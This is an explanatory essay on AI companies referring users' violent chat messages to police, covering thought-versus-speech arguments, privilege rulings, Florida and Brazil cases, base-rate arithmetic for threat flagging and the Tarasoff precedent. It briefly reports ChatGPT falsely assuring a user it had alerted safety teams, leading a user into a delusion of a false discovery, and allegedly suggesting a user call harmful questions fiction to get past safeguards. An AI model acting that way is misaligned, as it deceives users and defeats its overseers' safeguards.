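Anthropic now tells Claude to more or less rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. The instruction is in the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic accepts that such a report could be justified in principle, but it thinks that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious damage and that society has no arrangements for dealing with reports from an AI. Claude may still object to a request or refuse to help. Anthropic can also still make a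 referral itself, as it did in Florida.

Chatbots can also claim to have made reports when they have not. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* describes a man named Brooks, whom ChatGPT had persuaded over several weeks that he had made a great mathematical discovery. When he realised he hadn't, he told ChatGPT he needed to report the matter to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and assured him several times that it had alerted the safety teams. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could not do this. Someone who confesses a violent plan to a chatbot therefore can't rely on its answer about whether anyone else will read the confession.

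## Whether telling a chatbot is thinking, speaking or acting

The woman in Florida told deputies that she used Claude like a diary. If that describes what she was doing, Anthropic reported something close to her thoughts. Critics of referrals rest their central argument on this comparison:

1. Many people use chatbots to think. They type out a worry, a grudge or a plan to see what they make of it, as other people do in a diary.
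2. Someone who does this is not telling anybody anything, so the words are closer to thought than to speech.
3. Nobody should police thought.
4. A company that scans such conversations for signs of intent, and reports some of the people who typed them, is therefore policing thought.

None of the critics Al-Sibai quoted in August 2025 set out all four steps. Katherine Pickering Antonova, the historian who joked about Stalin, seems to assume something like them. Charles McGuinness, an AI developer, recalled Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance and suspected that "interesting" chats were already going to the US government. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about criminal lawyers, who often have to write about crimes in confidence. The claim that writing can be a form of thinking comes from philosophers and legal scholars who published before ChatGPT existed.

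Other critics don't rely on this argument. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) objects that outsiders can't see who makes the decision to report, how quickly or by what threshold, but does not say that Anthropic should have kept quiet about the threats it reported. Anthropic could meet that objection by publishing its procedure, but this would not satisfy someone who thinks the company shouldn't be reading the chats at all.

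### Thinking outside the head

The second step needs the most support. Critics can find some in the extended-mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998. They argued that thinking can extend beyond the brain. On their view, if a Scrabble player who rearranges letters in her head is thinking, so is one who shuffles the tiles on her rack to find a word. A notebook can likewise serve as memory for someone with dementia.

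McCarthy-Jones (2019), in *The Autonomous Mind*, lists three conditions that Clark and Chalmers set for treating something as part of a person's mind. The person must rarely act without consulting it, have easy access to its contents, and accept them automatically. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers doubted that the internet would qualify. McCarthy-Jones thinks that a search engine on a phone now does, and concludes that internet searches "have become thought".

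A chatbot that someone opens a dozen times a day meets the first two conditions about as well as a search engine does. The third is more doubtful, because many users argue with ChatGPT's answers. Clark and Chalmers also had in mind places where people look things up, and the woman in Florida wasn't looking anything up. The Scrabble tiles are a better comparison for a man who types out his anger to find out how angry he is. Unlike the tiles, though, ChatGPT produces sentences the user didn't write and sometimes ideas he hadn't had, so the exchange is more like talking with a friend.

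Even if a chat is part of someone's mind, other people may still be entitled to look at it. By the same reasoning, a mathematician's blackboard would be part of her mind, yet her colleagues read it through the open door. The critic still has to show that the user has a right to keep the chat private.

In *Freedom of Thought for the Extended Mind* (2010), the legal scholar Marc Blitz considers whether the US Constitution allows officials to restrict technologies that change how people think, such as neurofeedback devices or psychiatric drugs that improve concentration. He argues that the power to reshape a person's thinking belongs to that person, not the government. A critic could reasonably use this argument against a law that forbade people to discuss violence with ChatGPT. But Blitz was writing about officials who take a tool away. A company that reads a user's chats lets him keep using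 the chatbot, at least until it closes his account, and the constitutional limits Blitz relies on apply to the government, not to private companies.

### A right without exceptions

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty in force since 1976, guarantees freedom of thought, and no government may limit that freedom for any reason. Governments may restrict speech, and they may intrude on privacy if they have a good enough justification. A court can therefore weigh Owen's chat about stabbing Ruth against her safety if the chat is speech or a private paper, but not if it is thought.

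McCarthy-Jones wants diaries, notebooks and internet searches to count as thought, which has stronger protection than speech. He divides freedom of thought into the rights not to reveal one's thoughts, not to be punished for them and not to have them manipulated. He also thinks the law must protect people from companies as well as states. The critics need this point because companies do the scanning.

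He especially wants to protect what philosophers call second-order thought, in which someone steps back from an impulse and asks whether it fits the values he has chosen. This suggests the most sympathetic case for the critics. A man who types that he keeps imagining hitting his wife, and asks what is wrong with him, is doing that kind of thinking, and a visit from the police might stop him from doing it.

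But if searches count as thought, absolute protection would prevent courts from ever examining a murderer's search for untraceable poisons, even with a warrant and after a body had been found. McCarthy-Jones calls for a public debate about how to balance risk against mental autonomy. If the right is absolute, that balancing has to happen earlier, when judges decide what counts as thought, and he points out that nobody has given them a definition.

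A narrower rule would give the critics much of what they want. Courts could refuse to convict anyone for a private chat, as Mendlow would refuse to convict the man with the napkin, but still admit the chat as evidence of something else the user had done. Companies could still make referrals under that rule.

### Privacy like a therapist's

In 2025 Sam Altman called for a different protection, which would give conversations with ChatGPT the kind of privacy that people have with a "therapist or a lawyer or a doctor". Lawyers call this a privilege, a rule that lets someone keep a confidential conversation out of court. Therapists can break a confidence when a patient seems likely to kill someone, so OpenAI's referrals need not contradict Altman's call, although Al-Sibai thought they seemed to.

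The proposal helps the critics less than it appears to. People need a privilege only for what they tell somebody else, since nobody else can testify to a thought they kept to themselves. Anyone who asks for a therapist's confidentiality has therefore more or less conceded that the user is talking, and has to defend his privacy on that basis. That may be the better basis, because the case for letting people talk freely to a therapist doesn't depend on any theory about where the mind ends.

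American courts have only begun to deal with the question. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) describes two federal rulings from February 2026. In New York, Judge Rakoff held that a criminal defendant named Heppner had no privilege over documents he had generated with Claude, a public AI tool. A brief from NAAG (2026), the association of US state attorneys general, gives some of the reasons: Claude's terms allowed its developer to disclose what users typed, and Heppner had used it without instructions from his lawyer. In Michigan, a magistrate judge protected the ChatGPT queries of a woman representing herself in an employment case, under a doctrine that covers material people prepare for a lawsuit.

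The Michigan ruling comes closer to protecting a chat as thinking, because working out a legal argument is mental work. But it would not help someone who types a threat when no lawsuit is pending or expected.

### What defenders answer

Defenders reply that a chat, unlike a diary in a drawer, goes to a company that can read it. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's privacy policy, which since 10 September has allowed the company to share personal data with the police when "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. The title quotes Carmine Marceno, the sheriff whose office the woman in Florida allegedly threatened.

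This is true, but a phone company can also listen to calls, and nobody concludes that callers are talking to the phone company. A company's ability to read a message doesn't show that the user meant anybody to read it. The reply rebuts the charge of mind-reading, since the user did send the words, but not Wallace-Wolf's complaint that reading a diary uninvited wrongs its writer. A defender can say that users invite the reading when they accept the terms, but the invitation is weak because most people never open that document.

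Defenders can also say that asking for help with a plan is a step towards carrying it out. Suppose Owen types three messages in one evening. He writes that he hates Ruth, then that he will stab her on Friday, and then he asks which door she uses when she leaves the ministry. The first message could be a diary entry. The second announces an intention. The third is an attempt to gather information, and an answer would bring him closer to killing her. Nobody would describe the question about the shotgun's safety catch, typed three minutes before the shooting at Florida State University, as reflection. The defenders' reply seems right for requests like these, but it covers nothing else, and the woman in Florida did not ask Claude for help with anything in her reported messages.

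The third reply is that a report is not a punishment. OpenAI can't imprison anyone, and the police may decide that a referral is worthless. But the company knows that a report can lead to jail. Darren Zhou, the Florida analyst who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, spent two days in jail and had to post a $100,000 bond. *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) reports that his employer, Goldman Sachs, dismissed him in June, two months before his plea. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody on accusations he denies.

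A search does less harm, but still a good deal. Even if officers find only a kitchen knife in Owen's flat, they have gone through his papers, perhaps taken his laptop, and started gossip among his neighbours. In Chicago, Robert McDaniel blamed that kind of gossip for his being shot.

Rehnquist would say that none of this is punishment, as he said of Salerno's detention, and he would probably be right in law. That legal point doesn't help someone who has lost his job. Defenders have to argue that the harm is justified even though no court has tried the person, and whether it is justified depends heavily on how often the reports are right. The argument is easy to make in Zhou's case, because he had done much more than type.

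### Four cases

Company reports led the police to all four of the people below. No court has yet convicted any of them for chatbot messages alone.

| User | What the user allegedly typed | What has happened since | What a court has punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Florida | A plan to kill his former girlfriend | Arrest, guilty plea, eight years' probation | Stalking, written threats and using a communications device to commit a felony |
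| Farmer, Brazil | Plans to kill his son and attack police officers | 54 days in custody, then an electronic bracelet | Nothing yet |
| Claude user, San Francisco | A plan to kill Anthropic's chief executive | Account closed; no arrest or charge by 4 September | Nothing |
| Claude user, Florida | Threats to shoot up a sheriff's office | Arrest and a felony charge | Nothing yet |

Zhou began confiding in ChatGPT in March 2026, after his girlfriend of six months broke up with him. She did it by phone because she feared his reaction, according to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). His messages moved from the break-up to kidnapping, rape, murder and suicide, and by May he was threatening her family as well. A deputy read two months of the logs, which left out ChatGPT's replies. Berrien reports in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* that the deputy found a pattern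 of rehearsal and planning, not just "vague emotional outbursts".

爱范儿 reports that in some of the chats Zhou told ChatGPT that the woman did not yet know about the threats. This detail favours the critics, because those messages, at least, look like something he was keeping to himself.

But he was also texting her from temporary numbers. On her 21st birthday he sent her explicit threats of sexual assault. Another message contained only the name of the place where she was at that moment. Lopez reports that he also sent her pictures of a rifle, a pistol, a shotgun, zip ties and latex gloves, though Berrien says only that the man told ChatGPT he had sent them.

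Without the referral, the police might never have learned of this. The woman told investigators that she had not reported Zhou because she still had feelings for him and hoped he would go no further. When officers came to check that she was safe, they learned that she had saved screenshots of many of his messages. Colton (2026) writes in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* that the anonymous messages matched details unique to Zhou.

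Zhou faced up to 25 years in prison on the three charges. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to all of them, and the judge "withheld adjudication", meaning he sentenced him without entering a formal conviction. Zhou may not own a weapon or contact the victim for eight years. He must also attend a programme for abusers, have a mental health evaluation and take random drug and alcohol tests. The judge said he had accepted the deal only because the victim agreed to it.

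Zhou's sentence can rest on what he did to the woman, because his messages to her would probably support all three charges even without the chat logs. The logs started the investigation and made those messages look more dangerous. Without his messages to her, the stalking charge would fail, because nobody can stalk a woman by writing to ChatGPT. The charge of making written threats might survive, but only if a court accepted that a message to a chatbot can be a threat. Zhou's plea meant that no court had to decide this.

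Chatbot logs usually reach a court without the company having reported the user. Waldvogel and De Vynck, in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, counted 12 court cases in two years that cited such logs, and warn that the police need not present everything they collect. In many of these cases, an officer or an opposing lawyer had found the logs on the user's own device, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. Companies had reported the user in only a handful.

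A man in San Francisco told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic called the police the following Tuesday morning and closed his account. He told a local newspaper that he had been joking. Because he typed the words into Anthropic's own product, they reached people who could reasonably take them as a threat to themselves, which weakens the comparison with a diary. It also means that Anthropic was judging a danger to its own staff, which is a good reason to leave the decision to the police.

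The Brazilian farmer's case is still open. He allegedly also talked of harming himself, and according to Lopez, his motive for the plan against his son was to avoid child support. The OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, credits the arrest with preventing harm, but nobody can know that from his messages alone.

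### Threats that only a machine was meant to read

The charge against the woman in Florida concerns only what she typed to Claude, so her case tests the critics' argument better than Zhou's does. At 5.10 am on 26 September, she allegedly sent the threat to shoot up the sheriff's office. The message about the new gun, sent at 1.07 the next morning, also included the words "100% last chance", which Dellinger quotes from press accounts of the arrest report. Court records list a felony charge dated 30 September under section 836.10 of the Florida statutes. The court set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November.

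Florida's statute, *Written or electronic threats to kill, do bodily injury* (Florida Senate, 2024), makes it a crime to send, post or transmit a threat to kill or injure another person, or to carry out a mass shooting, "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", so the threat does not have to reach its target. Until 2021 the law was narrower for threats against individuals. According to an earlier Florida Senate analysis, a threat to kill had to be sent to the person threatened or a member of that person's family. The looser test, that someone else could view the threat, applied only to threats of mass shootings or terrorism. Under the old wording, Zhou's texts to his former girlfriend would have counted, but his messages about her to ChatGPT almost certainly would not.

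A prosecutor can make a simple case under the present wording. The woman sent the messages to Anthropic's computers, the company's policies allow staff to read flagged chats, and someone did read them.

Her lawyer could object that, under this reading, a threat in a diary saved to online storage is a felony because the storage company is able to open the file, while the same threat in a paper diary is not. Legislators who wrote about sending and posting were presumably thinking of people who show their threats to others. A judge could avoid the odd result by holding that "may be viewed" covers only messages the sender expects a person to see.

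The word "threat" gives her a second defence. Under *Counterman*, prosecutors must show that she was at least reckless about how others would take her words. Pumphrey Law Firm's *Is It Illegal to Threaten a School Shooting in Florida?* goes further and lists intent to make a true threat among the things the state must prove. Either standard is hard to meet if she believed that only software would process her words. The phrase "last chance" helps the prosecution a little because an ultimatum, unlike a diary entry, is usually addressed to someone, but she may have been addressing Claude.

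These messages also could not have frightened anyone at the sheriff's office until Anthropic passed them on, so in that sense the company delivered the threat as well as reporting it. Another reason for the state to act is that she might have meant what she wrote. That is a strong reason for deputies to go to her house and find out whether she had a gun, but a weaker reason to convict her of making a threat, because the offence does not depend on whether she would have carried it out. If a court convicted her on the messages alone, while accepting that she expected no human to read them, the critics would have a case very close to a thought crime.

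In another Florida case, police in Daytona Beach arrested a 15-year-old girl on 30 October after she allegedly typed "how to kill the president" and "im just kidding" on her school laptop, according to *Florida teen arrested for typing 'how to kill the president'* (Frigerio, 2026). The first phrase doesn't express an intention to do anything, and it has the form of an internet search, which is the kind of writing McCarthy-Jones most wants to protect.

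Whether the woman with the diary was reckless depends partly on what she had heard. Newspapers had reported Zhou's plea, and OpenAI's part in his arrest, six weeks before she wrote to Claude. If she had followed that story, she could hardly say it had never occurred to her that a person might read her chats. Anyone who saw Sheriff Marceno's warning after her own arrest has had the same notice. Each publicised arrest will make the next prosecution easier, because fewer users will be able to say honestly that they thought nobody would read what they wrote.

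## How often a flag would be wrong

An innocent person who is referred can lose a job or spend a night in jail, so the case for referrals depends partly on how many of the people referred were really going to hurt someone. Outsiders can't work this out for any particular company. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, read 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found that none gave the specific facts that determine whether someone is referred. They also cite a study by Christakis, who notes that companies have mostly not disclosed their error rates. But arithmetic shows why even a very good detector would mostly flag harmless people.

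### The arithmetic of rare events

Three measures describe how well a detector works:

- Sensitivity is the share of real attackers that it flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of everyone else that it flags.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are real attackers.

A reviewer looking at a flag needs the third. It depends on the other two and on the base rate, and Bayes' rule gives the relation:

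positive predictive value = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Here, s is the sensitivity, q is the false-positive rate and π is the base rate. The numerator is the share of all users who are attackers and are flagged. The denominator is the share of all users who are flagged, rightly or wrongly.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. The other numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that one in a million of those users, or 900 people, is about to attack somebody, and that the software flags 90 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 810 attackers and about 900,000 other people, so about one flag in 1,100 would be right.

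The flag still carries a lot of information, since a flagged user is about 900 times more likely to be an attacker than a user picked at random. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calls s divided by q the likelihood ratio, which is 900 here. For half the flags to be right at this base rate, the ratio would have to be about a million.

For this reason, companies have people review flags before reporting anyone to the police. Suppose the reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the real attackers they see and dismiss 99 per cent of the other cases.

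| Stage | About to attack | Not about to attack | Share who are about to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 900 | 899,999,100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by software | 810 | about 900,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Passed on by reviewers | 648 | about 9,000 | 1 in 15 |

Review makes a report about 75 times more likely to be right. But reviewers also dismiss 162 attackers, on top of the 90 that the software missed, so 252 of the 900 go unreported. For half the reports to be right without missing more attackers, reviewers could wrongly pass on only about one in 1,400 harmless cases.

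Even these figures are generous to the reviewers, because they assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's. A realistic murder scene that fools a classifier may also fool a tired reviewer. Reviewing 900,000 flags at ten minutes each would also take about 3,750 people a full working week.

The example would send more than 9,000 people's names to the police every week, whereas OpenAI reported a little over 200 in three months, so the example can't be used to estimate OpenAI's mistakes. Even if every one of OpenAI's referrals was wrong, the company unfairly reported only a few hundred people. The public may have more reason to worry about the number of attackers that such a selective system misses, which nobody outside the company can estimate either.

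### What the example leaves out

Companies also look for lesser harms, such as stalking or ordinary assault. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is about to commit one. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, the software would flag 810,000 users correctly and about 899,000 wrongly, so 47 per cent of its flags would be right. A company could not fairly use that figure to defend a response meant for massacres. Pollanen finds a similar problem with the tools American judges use to assess defendants awaiting trial. Studies often report how well these tools predict any new arrest, which happens to 20 to 30 per cent of defendants, but judges also use them to predict violent crime, for which the rate is 2 to 5 per cent.

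Flags also differ in strength. Zhou gave ChatGPT a victim, a method and a deadline, and his messages deserved a reviewer's time far more than an angry remark about a boss would. If the software scores each conversation, reviewers can start with the highest scores, where more of the flags are right. But a stricter cut-off misses more attackers. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores can't remove this trade-off, because it leaves the users in the same order.

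The acceptable error rate depends on what happens to the people flagged. If one report in 15 is right, the police would have to detain 15 people to stop one attack. Few people would accept that, but most would accept ending 15 chats for the same result. Pollanen applies the argument only to decisions such as detention and does not rule out using predictions for milder measures.

The example also treats all users alike, although some write far more than others. In an earlier paper, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), Pollanen imagines a system that checks everyone for 1,000 warning signs and flags anyone who shows at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of showing each sign, so he shows five on average. In a city of a million innocent people, the system flags about 226. By the same calculation, it would flag about 83,000 if it checked 2,000 signs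 with the same threshold.

A lonely man who talks to ChatGPT all day has many more chances to say something alarming than a man who asks it for recipes. If a company looks for patterns across each user's whole history, its software will flag the lonely man more often, even if he is no more dangerous, unless the threshold for a flag rises with the amount of text.

### How well people predict violence

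In 1958 the police in Rochester, New York, arrested Johnnie Baxstrom for assault. He became mentally ill in prison. When his sentence ended in 1961, psychiatrists said he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital, so the state kept him in a secure hospital run by its prison department. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the Supreme Court held that New York had denied him equal protection of the law, partly because other patients could have a jury decide whether to commit them. The state then moved 967 patients from its two secure hospitals to ordinary ones, where the staff were afraid of them.

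Over the next four years, only 26 of the 967 patients went back to a secure hospital, Steadman reports in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*. In a sample of 246 patients, 20 per cent had some record of an assault. Hospitals released 121 of the sample into the community, and courts later convicted nine of them of a crime.

If "dangerous" meant that a patient would assault someone within four years, the psychiatrists were wrong about four patients in five. But these patients were 47 on average and had spent about 14 years in secure hospitals, and half were still in hospital when the study ended. Steadman warned that they were not typical of new patients. The psychiatrists' judgment may still have had some value. Among 359 patients they had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling, only 6 per cent had a recorded assault, although those patients were also considerably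 older.

Steadman then looked for a way to identify the 26 in advance. They were younger, and on a 15-point scale of criminal history they averaged 9.2, compared with 6.0 for all the men. But more than 90 per cent of the patients who scored 9 or above never returned. The scale distinguished the two groups but was of little use for judging an individual, because so few patients returned.

Baxstrom himself left hospital in May 1966 and died within weeks, during epileptic seizures. The psychiatrist Jonas Rappeport, in *A Response to "Implications from the Baxstrom Experience"*, mentions evidence that Baxstrom had stopped taking his medication. A study that counts only assaults doesn't record that kind of harm.

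Psychiatrists have since replaced much of their unaided judgment with checklists and scoring systems. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined studies of nine such tools, covering 24,847 people in 13 countries. The tools for violence rated 92 per cent of the people who became violent as moderate or high risk, but they gave the same rating to 64 per cent of those who did not. In the typical study, 41 per cent of the people rated moderate or high risk went on to commit violence.

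That 41 per cent depends on who was studied, since 32 per cent of people in the typical sample became violent. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.4. If such a tool flagged one of the ChatGPT users in the example, the estimated chance of that person carrying out an attack would rise from one in a million to about one and a half in a million. The tools were better at identifying people who would not become violent, as 91 per cent of those rated low risk committed no violence. Fazel and colleagues concluded that courts and hospitals should not rely on the tools alone to decide whether to detain or release someone.

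*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), an updated review of 50 studies of people leaving secure hospitals, found little improvement. Most of the studies reported only how often a tool gave a higher score to a person who reoffended than to one who did not. Guessing would get 50 per cent on this measure, and the four tools with enough good evidence got between 64 and 72 per cent for violent crime. The reviewers rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias.

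Tools for assessing possible terrorists have even less evidence behind them. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* found 20 studies of six tools, and in every study the researchers already knew who had turned to violence.

OpenAI's reviewers know less about a user than a hospital knows about its patients. But they may have a recent statement from the user that they are going to kill someone, which most of these tools were not designed around.

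### What attackers say beforehand

Threat assessment specialists use "leakage" to mean telling a third party about an intention to attack. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, studied 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. They found that 79 (46.5 per cent) had leaked their intentions, including 12 of the 13 who attacked schools below college level.

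The study included only people who attacked, so it measured how many attackers talk about it first, which is a kind of sensitivity. The police need to know how many of the people who talk about a shooting go on to attack. That can't be worked out from figures like these, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that anyone who talks about a shooting is likely to carry one out. Suppose that 100 people carry out shootings and 50 of them talk about it first. If another 500,000 people say similar things out of anger or as a joke, only about one talker in 10,000 is an attacker. If just 50 others say such things, the figure is one in two, and the study's results fit both cases equally well.

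*Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* makes the same point about other warning signs, such as isolation and resentment. Many people show them, but only a tiny fraction carry out a mass shooting. Leakage itself can take the form of a joke.

The share of attackers who leak also depends on what researchers count. Peterson and colleagues list earlier studies that put it between 58 and 87 per cent. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* distinguishes leakage from "leaking", a wider term that includes an interest in earlier crimes. A company that looked for leaking would catch more attackers, but it would also flag people who are just interested in true crime.

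Only 35 of the 170 attackers had specifically threatened a shooting. The rest of those who leaked had spoken of violence in general. A rule that requires a detailed plan would have missed at least 135 of the attackers, even if they had told a chatbot everything they told other people. This is good evidence for the looser criteria that OpenAI adopted after Tumbler Ridge, though they will also cover many more harmless users.

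Leakage can also come too late. According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, the man who attacked a synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 posted often on the social network Gab but kept any explicit plan to himself. His only leakage was a post he made about one minute before the attack.

Nobody knows whether attackers tell chatbots more than they tell people. In the American study, most of those who leaked did so in person, but much of the period it covered was before social media. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites an experiment in which people were less afraid to disclose things to an on-screen interviewer when they believed it was fully automated. If that holds for violent thoughts, companies will see more real plans than a friend would, and also more passing fantasies that nobody used to hear about.

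### Testing software on threats, jokes and dialect

Language models can recognise threatening language quite well. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) trained three small models on 915 threatening texts and varying numbers of harmless ones. They evaluated the models with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a score out of 100. The two best models scored between 92 and 96 with 1,000 harmless texts, and between 81 and 90 with 5,000.

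Bayes' rule predicts such a drop when threats become rarer. Even in the harder test, threats made up about 15 per cent of the texts, more than 150,000 times the base rate in the ChatGPT example. The labels also describe only the wording, not whether the writer meant to hurt anyone, so even a perfect score would leave the reviewer's main question unanswered.

Chatbot users mention violence for many reasons. OpenAI says this talk can be "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous". Recent studies have tested models on several kinds of misleading text, but mostly to see whether they could detect insults, offensive language or harmful requests, not plans to kill.

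*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs the same question with an innocent motive and a malicious one. For instance, a camper may ask how to light a fire without matches, and an arsonist could ask in exactly the same words. Software that sees only the question must treat both people alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI describes a grader that sorts requests as benign, malicious or unclear. The third category avoids a guess about intent, but someone still has to decide how to handle those requests.

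A chatbot can at least ask users why they want something. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether models become more helpful when a user with a harmful-looking request explains its harmless purpose over several messages. Such a conversation would help a novelist, but it might also help an attacker with a good cover story. ChatGPT allegedly suggested such a story to Van Rootselaar by telling her to call her questions fictional.

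**Jokes and venting.** In *Moderating Harm* (2025), researchers asked GPT, Gemini and Claude to find bullying in YouTube comments. GPT flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", which human reviewers considered ordinary exaggeration. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that models flagged mild swearing in idioms but passed some harmful texts that lacked the usual wording of a threat. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that false alarms about toxic language were most strongly associated with political topics, so people who vent about politicians may be especially likely to be wrongly flagged.

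A 2019 study summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that newer models were also more likely to wrongly detect anger and disgust in such texts. In *Not Safe for All* (2026), researchers translated 4,616 prompts for image generators into five dialects. One safety filter flagged harmless prompts in African American English, while another missed harmful ones.

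If a threat detector made the same mistake, with twice the false-positive rate for speakers of one dialect, it would flag twice as many harmless speakers of that dialect. The chance that a flag on a speaker of that dialect was right would also halve, from about one in 1,100 to one in 2,200. A reviewer who gave every flag the same weight would unknowingly treat those speakers unfairly.

**Warning signs spread over a conversation.** Peart and colleagues worked with mental health support workers on nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, a user gave five worrying hints in an ordinary conversation, either in one message or scattered over many. Four models, including GPT-5.5, replied adequately in 26 to 59 per cent of conversations when the hints came together, but in only 3 to 6 per cent when they were scattered. Two Claude models did much better, at 68 to 97 per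 cent and 59 to 87 per cent respectively. The study tested the chatbots' replies, not the separate software that flags accounts, and none of its scenarios involved planning an attack. Still, it supports the worry that software may miss a plan that Owen spreads over several chats.

These studies measured whether software agrees with human labels or gives the reply experts wanted. None of them tracked what the people who wrote the texts did next, so their scores can't be used in Bayes' rule as the sensitivity of a detector of future attackers.

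### When the response hides the answer

A company that wanted to measure how often its flags were wrong would face the same problem as police who patrol where software predicts crime, because acting on a prediction may prevent the predicted event. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) finds this problem in American school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate and then give them extra help. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) says that predictive scores can become "victims of their own success".

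Suppose OpenAI reports Owen, an officer visits him and Ruth comes to no harm. OpenAI can say the visit saved her life, and Owen can say he was never going to hurt her. He is a false positive only if he would have left her alone without the visit, which nobody can observe. Anderton's figure of 99.8 per cent in Dick's story has the same weakness.

The problem gets worse if a company uses the results to train its software. The record would show an alarming message followed by no attack, and the software could learn that such messages are harmless. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns of this in medicine, where a model retrained after successful treatment may underestimate the risk to future patients who go untreated.

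The Baxstrom patients were so informative because a court made the state stop doing what the psychiatrists had recommended. No company could decently copy that by deliberately not reporting some users who seem about to kill. But OpenAI's reviewers presumably differ in strictness, and if the company assigned borderline cases to them at random, researchers could compare what later happened to the users. Pollanen cites a study that made a similar comparison between American defendants who had been assigned more or less at random to strict and lenient judges. It found that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about half a percentage point.

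Such a comparison would need police records and many more than 200 cases a quarter. It would also have to count outcomes that are more common than murder, such as arrests for assault.

Until someone does this, the best evidence is what officers find when they arrive. They can record whether the user owns a weapon, has contacted the intended victim or has travelled to the place he named. In Zhou's case they found his messages to his former girlfriend, but even those could not show whether he would have killed her.

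## Whether companies should have to report their users

In the United States, a chatbot company whose reviewers read a believable plan to kill someone is allowed to close the account and tell nobody. Therapists in most states, however, have a duty to warn or protect, which means they must take steps to keep other people safe if a patient seems dangerous. Some lawyers want to give companies like OpenAI a similar duty.

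### The therapists who told the police

The duty comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Hospital staff decided that Poddar needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police. Officers detained him briefly, thought he seemed rational and released him after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. According to her parents' account, which the court had to take as true at that stage, Moore's superior then directed that no one take further action to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her on 27 October 1969, two months after confiding in Moore.

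Tarasoff's parents sued the therapists and the police. American law doesn't normally require people to stop others from committing crimes, but it makes exceptions for some relationships, such as that between a jailer and a prisoner. The majority held that therapists and patients also have such a relationship. If a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone, he must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, he might warn the victim, call the police or do something else. Justice Mathew Tobriner accepted that patients need confidentiality but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". The campus police had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so they didn't owe her this duty.

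Justice Stanley Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, because these therapists had predicted violence. He objected to holding therapists responsible for dangers they had failed to foresee, since he doubted that the profession had any reliable standards for predicting violence. Justice William Clark, in dissent, thought the duty would make violence more common. He expected that patients would avoid treatment or be less open with their therapists, and that therapists afraid of lawsuits would confine more people who were harmless.

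The case settled before a jury could decide whether the therapists had been negligent. It is a discouraging precedent for anyone who thinks a report to the police is enough. Moore did roughly what OpenAI does when it makes a referral, and the officers responded as many officers might. California now expects more than a police report, and a therapist there satisfies the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the intended victim and the police (Lior, 2026, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*).

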